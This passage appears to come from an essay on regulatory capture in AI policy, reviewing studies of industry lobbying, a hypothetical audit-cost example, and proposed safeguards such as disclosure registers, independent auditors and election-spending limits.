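Capture also varies in strength. Suppose a safety rule prevents $200 million of harm a year and costs $50 million to carry out, leaving the public $150 million better off. If companies influence the rule in ways that cost the public $60 million a year, it is still worth $90 million. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If the companies' influence cost the public $160 million instead, people would be better off without the rule. This is strong capture,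 which can justify repealing or replacing the rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect strong capture is rare, although people who allege capture often recommend deregulation.

### What studies of AI policy have found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society. The study excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

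Experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, control of information in 9, and donations and gifts in only 4. OpenAI's blueprint is a clear attempt at agenda-setting, since it offered legislators a list of 20 ideas.

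Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars. But a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want to turn what they already do into law, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's position in 2024 fits that description, since it already published a safety plan when it asked that California's courts consider the quality of a developer's plan.

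Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that they had. The interviews show which channels of influence the experts considered important, but not how often companies used them or whether they worked. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have suggested answers to the experts. The experts also proposed 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they may have disagreed about which outcomes would count as capture. The low number for donations is probably out of date, because the interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed.

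Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They sampled 75 of the articles from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025, and took the other 25 from articles that researchers had shared with one another.

Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. People who study capture naturally share articles about it, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how common lobbying is. The lower figure isn't reliable either, since reporters can only write about the lobbying they discover.

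Two labellers read each article separately, and they often disagreed. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They discussed these differences and dropped any labels they could not agree on. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes exaggerating what AI can do and disregarding existing laws, although a company that breaks copyright law doesn't change the law by doing so.

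Birhane and colleagues say they cannot connect the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. They still call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes further than their counts can support. The study is more useful as a record of arguments. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. Appeals to competitiveness appeared in 12, and in eight of those the annotators also found a government adopting the industry's framing of the issue. Some officials may have absorbed the industry's outlook, which scholars call cultural capture, but others may have held the same opinion before any company spoke to them.

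*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied what companies and others write when federal agencies ask for comments on AI policy. The study collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information, and kept 2,664 after removing very short submissions, copies from mass campaigns and unsuitable files. It used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

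In public comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. One theory of capture holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, but if they did so through public comments, one would expect them to cite a great deal of evidence. All kinds of organisation commonly cited their own work, and 38 commenters, including campaign groups and universities, made 55 per cent of these self-citations.

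Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone, a sound but narrow conclusion. A company can supply plenty of information without citing a source, for example by describing its own unpublished tests. It may also leave the detailed argument to its trade association, since associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. An executive who can arrange a meeting with the Speaker of the House also has less need of a well-referenced comment.

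The study also didn't measure whether agencies followed the advice. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss comments they reject so that their decisions will hold up in court.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It also predicts that lawyers, health care providers, universities, media companies and many others whose work AI threatens will press a central AI regulator for protection.

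Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* gives some idea of how many interests are involved. More than 3,500 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on AI in 2025. That is roughly ten times as many lobbyists as six of the largest technology companies had in mid-2026. The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once, and it doesn't measure whether the lobbying succeeded. The claim about moats is also open to doubt for AI developers. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, which could keep out competitors whatever his motive, and in 2026 Amodei called for government power to block dangerous models.

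### When an audit rule protects incumbents

Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* applied Stigler's worry to the blueprint, warning that safety rules could strengthen the largest companies by raising compliance costs for smaller ones. Whether they would depends mostly on how those costs are distributed.

Suppose every AI developer, large or small, must pay $5 million for a yearly audit. The figures in this example are invented.

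| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the audit | $2 billion | $4 million |
| Audit cost as a share of revenue | 0.025% | 10% |
| Result after the audit | Profit of $1.995 billion | Loss of $1 million |
| Audit cost if developers with revenue below $500 million are exempt | $5 million | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the audit barely affects the large developer but turns the small one's profit into a loss. Suppose there are ten such small developers and four close. They had combined sales of $200 million, and the large developer wins half of that business. At its usual 10 per cent profit margin, it earns an extra $10 million. After paying for its own audit, it is $5 million better off than it would be without the rule.

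With the exemption, the small developers stay in business and the large one is $5 million worse off. A safety rule therefore protects an incumbent when the incumbent gains more from the rule's burden on its rivals than it pays to comply.

A company with little revenue could still build a dangerous model, so legislators could base the exemption on what a model can do instead of on the company's revenue. They could also use taxpayers' money to pay for small developers' audits, which would keep the protection without putting those developers out of business.

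A threshold also gives developers just below it a reason to stay small or to delay reporting a sale. A developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $500 million would owe $5 million for an audit. But that is only 1 per cent of its revenue, which most companies could bear.

The example is most relevant to laws that cover much more than frontier models. A company that spends $1 billion training a model is unlikely to give up because of a $5 million audit. The cost of training already keeps most competitors out, even without regulation.

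### Testing a claim of capture

Carpenter and Moss say that anyone who alleges capture should be able to show that a rule departs from the public interest, that it moved towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry's deliberate pressure plausibly caused a good part of the move. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

| What to show | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
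|---|---|---|
| The rule departs from the public interest | It fails a standard that the critic stated in advance | It meets the standard, even if companies also profit |
| It moved towards the industry's wishes | Successive drafts drop or add what companies asked for | The drafts did not change, or became stricter |
| Industry pressure caused the move | Dated requests, meeting records and testimony from the people who made the change | Legislators had already decided, or other groups wanted the same change |

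People disagree about the public interest, so critics have to define it in a way that others can challenge. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws that Congress has passed as one measure. A regulator that serves companies at the expense of a law's purpose would fail that test. The measure works well for an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration, but Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so a critic of a federal AI bill must propose a standard. One possible standard is that no company should be able to release a model if an independent test finds that it could help an amateur build a biological weapon. Some people would reject that standard as too strict or too narrow, but they could still check a bill against it.

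Showing that a rule moved is often easier, because legislatures publish successive versions of their bills. New York's RAISE Act, for example, lost its audit requirement before it became law. But the first version can be a misleading baseline, because legislators sometimes include demands they expect to give up. A bill may also move towards the industry in one place and away from it in another. The federal FRONTIER Act apparently lost its predecessor's protection for whistleblowers but gained an emergency power to suspend models. Comparing drafts also misses bills that legislators never wrote because they feared a super PAC.

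Causation is the hardest part of regulatory capture to prove. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes a suggestive sequence of events in New York. Think Big, part of the Leading the Future network, spent $118,350 opposing Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Shortly after Think Big's advertisements began, Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering weakening the bill. The advertisements may have worried her, but she may also have made up her mind earlier or responded to arguments from companies not involved in the advertisements. Emails from her office and dated drafts of her changes would help show which explanation is right.

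Even a frank private document may be weak evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the federal railway commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", though its supervision was almost entirely nominal. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows what one interested lawyer expected, not what the commission did. A leaked memo from an AI company would likewise be good evidence of intent, but a researcher would still have to show that the plan worked.

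In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. But Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected reception. Similarly, many people outside the AI industry want a single national standard, so the companies' support for one would not prove that they had caused it.

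By this test, most accusations of capture will remain unproven, including some that are true, because the companies and officials involved usually have the best evidence and little reason to publish it.

### Disclosure

Moss and Carpenter argue that the United States already has more protection against capture than most people notice. Agencies must publish proposed rules and consider comments, courts can strike down decisions that lack a good basis, the White House reviews costs and benefits, and journalists expose scandals. Apart from journalism, these safeguards mainly apply when an agency makes a rule. But much of federal AI policy has come from private talks in the Senate and voluntary agreements at the White House. The public had no formal right to comment on the unpublished August framework, and a court would have little to review in a nonbinding agreement.

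Disclosing donors would help voters see who is paying for a campaign. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules, but groups can easily meet the existing ones on paper while hiding what they are meant to reveal. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleges that Leading the Future's two affiliates each sent more than 90 per cent of their spending in early 2026 to its Delaware suppliers. The suppliers had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

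Another safeguard could be to require companies to disclose the changes they suggest to a bill. A public register might show the date, the legislator's office and the proposed wording. That would provide much of the evidence needed to test for capture. Tran and colleagues could study thousands of comments because agencies publish them, but nobody can do the same for the marked-up drafts that companies send to Congress. The public learned the terms of Anthropic's draft federal bill in October only because somebody leaked it.

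A register would miss suggestions that lobbyists make by telephone or through a trade association, and those that a legislator's aide rewords. Small organisations would have more paperwork, and some experts might stop offering blunt advice. Congress would also have to impose the rule on its own members, who might not welcome it. These problems seem to be reasons to limit the register to written proposals from paid lobbyists rather than abandon it.

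Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. One thought that making lobbyists disclose their meetings with legislators would help only slightly, though another considered the existing lobbying law effective. Disclosure makes influence visible, but someone with the power to act still has to object to it.

### Government experts and independent evaluators

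A government that employs its own specialists can check what companies tell it. Moss and Carpenter describe research by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar on why some American agencies are more independent than others. The FDA and two other public health agencies had developed their own scientific expertise, which gave them more authority and freedom. The bureau that regulates firearms was much less independent of gun dealers. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, so that the government relies less on the industry's knowledge.

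People who understand frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them. One of Wei's experts predicted that the industry would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. An official who hopes for such a job may avoid offending a future employer. Stricter limits on moving between government and industry would reduce that temptation, but might also discourage good candidates and deprive the government of people with recent experience. McCarty suggests giving officials in complex fields training and careers that depend less on the industry, which would take years and a lot of money.

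It also matters who pays for technical staff in government. Wei and colleagues report that companies have helped fund them. A former congressional staffer told the researchers that extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be because the specialists spotted bad ideas or because they brought the industry's assumptions with them. Paying them from public funds would remove one reason for suspicion, but they might still share the outlook of the companies where they trained.

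Auditors face a similar conflict when the company they inspect hires them. Under both the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law, developers would hire their own auditors. Wei and colleagues suggest independent funding to reduce the conflict.

For example, ten large developers could each pay $5 million a year into a public fund, and a government agency could use the $50 million to assign auditors to them. The developers would still bear the cost but could no longer dismiss an auditor for a bad report. They would still control much of the access to their models, so the law would also have to specify what an auditor may see. The agency could also come under pressure to appoint friendly firms. One expert told Wei and colleagues that auditors and company staff attend many of the same events, where auditors can absorb the industry's views even if their pay is independent.

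Several regulators may be harder to capture than one because, as economists have argued, companies would have to win over more officials. A state attorney general could enforce the FRONTIER Act even if the federal government had grown too close to the companies. But McCarty's work suggests a drawback in a field where expertise is scarce. If the few specialists are spread across five agencies, each agency may depend more on the companies than a single well-staffed one would. The case for letting states enforce a federal standard is therefore clearer than the case for asking every state to build its own laboratory for testing models.

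### Limits on election money

The Campaign Legal Center's other reforms concern election spending. It wants stronger, better-enforced rules to make sure outside groups are independent of the candidates and parties they help. Its most ambitious proposal is to overturn the legal framework that lets corporations and billionaires spend unlimited sums on elections.

Congress could pass stronger rules to keep super PACs independent of candidates, but they would have little effect if the election commission had too few members to enforce them, as it did in October. Even if enforced, these rules would not stop a super PAC from threatening legislators, since it can attack a candidate without speaking to their opponent.

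Ending unlimited spending would be much harder. The Supreme Court based its 2010 decision in *Citizens United* on the constitutional right to free speech, so an ordinary law cannot overturn it. The court would have to overrule the decision, or two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states would have to approve a constitutional amendment. Supporters of the decision argue that limits on spending are limits on political speech. The limits would apply to both Public First and Leading the Future.

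A spending limit would reduce the threat that a company's leaders or investors could pose to a legislator like Bores, but it would leave lobbying, research grants and policy papers largely unaffected. Wei's experts considered agenda-setting more important than donations, and even a strict campaign finance law would have allowed OpenAI to publish its blueprint.
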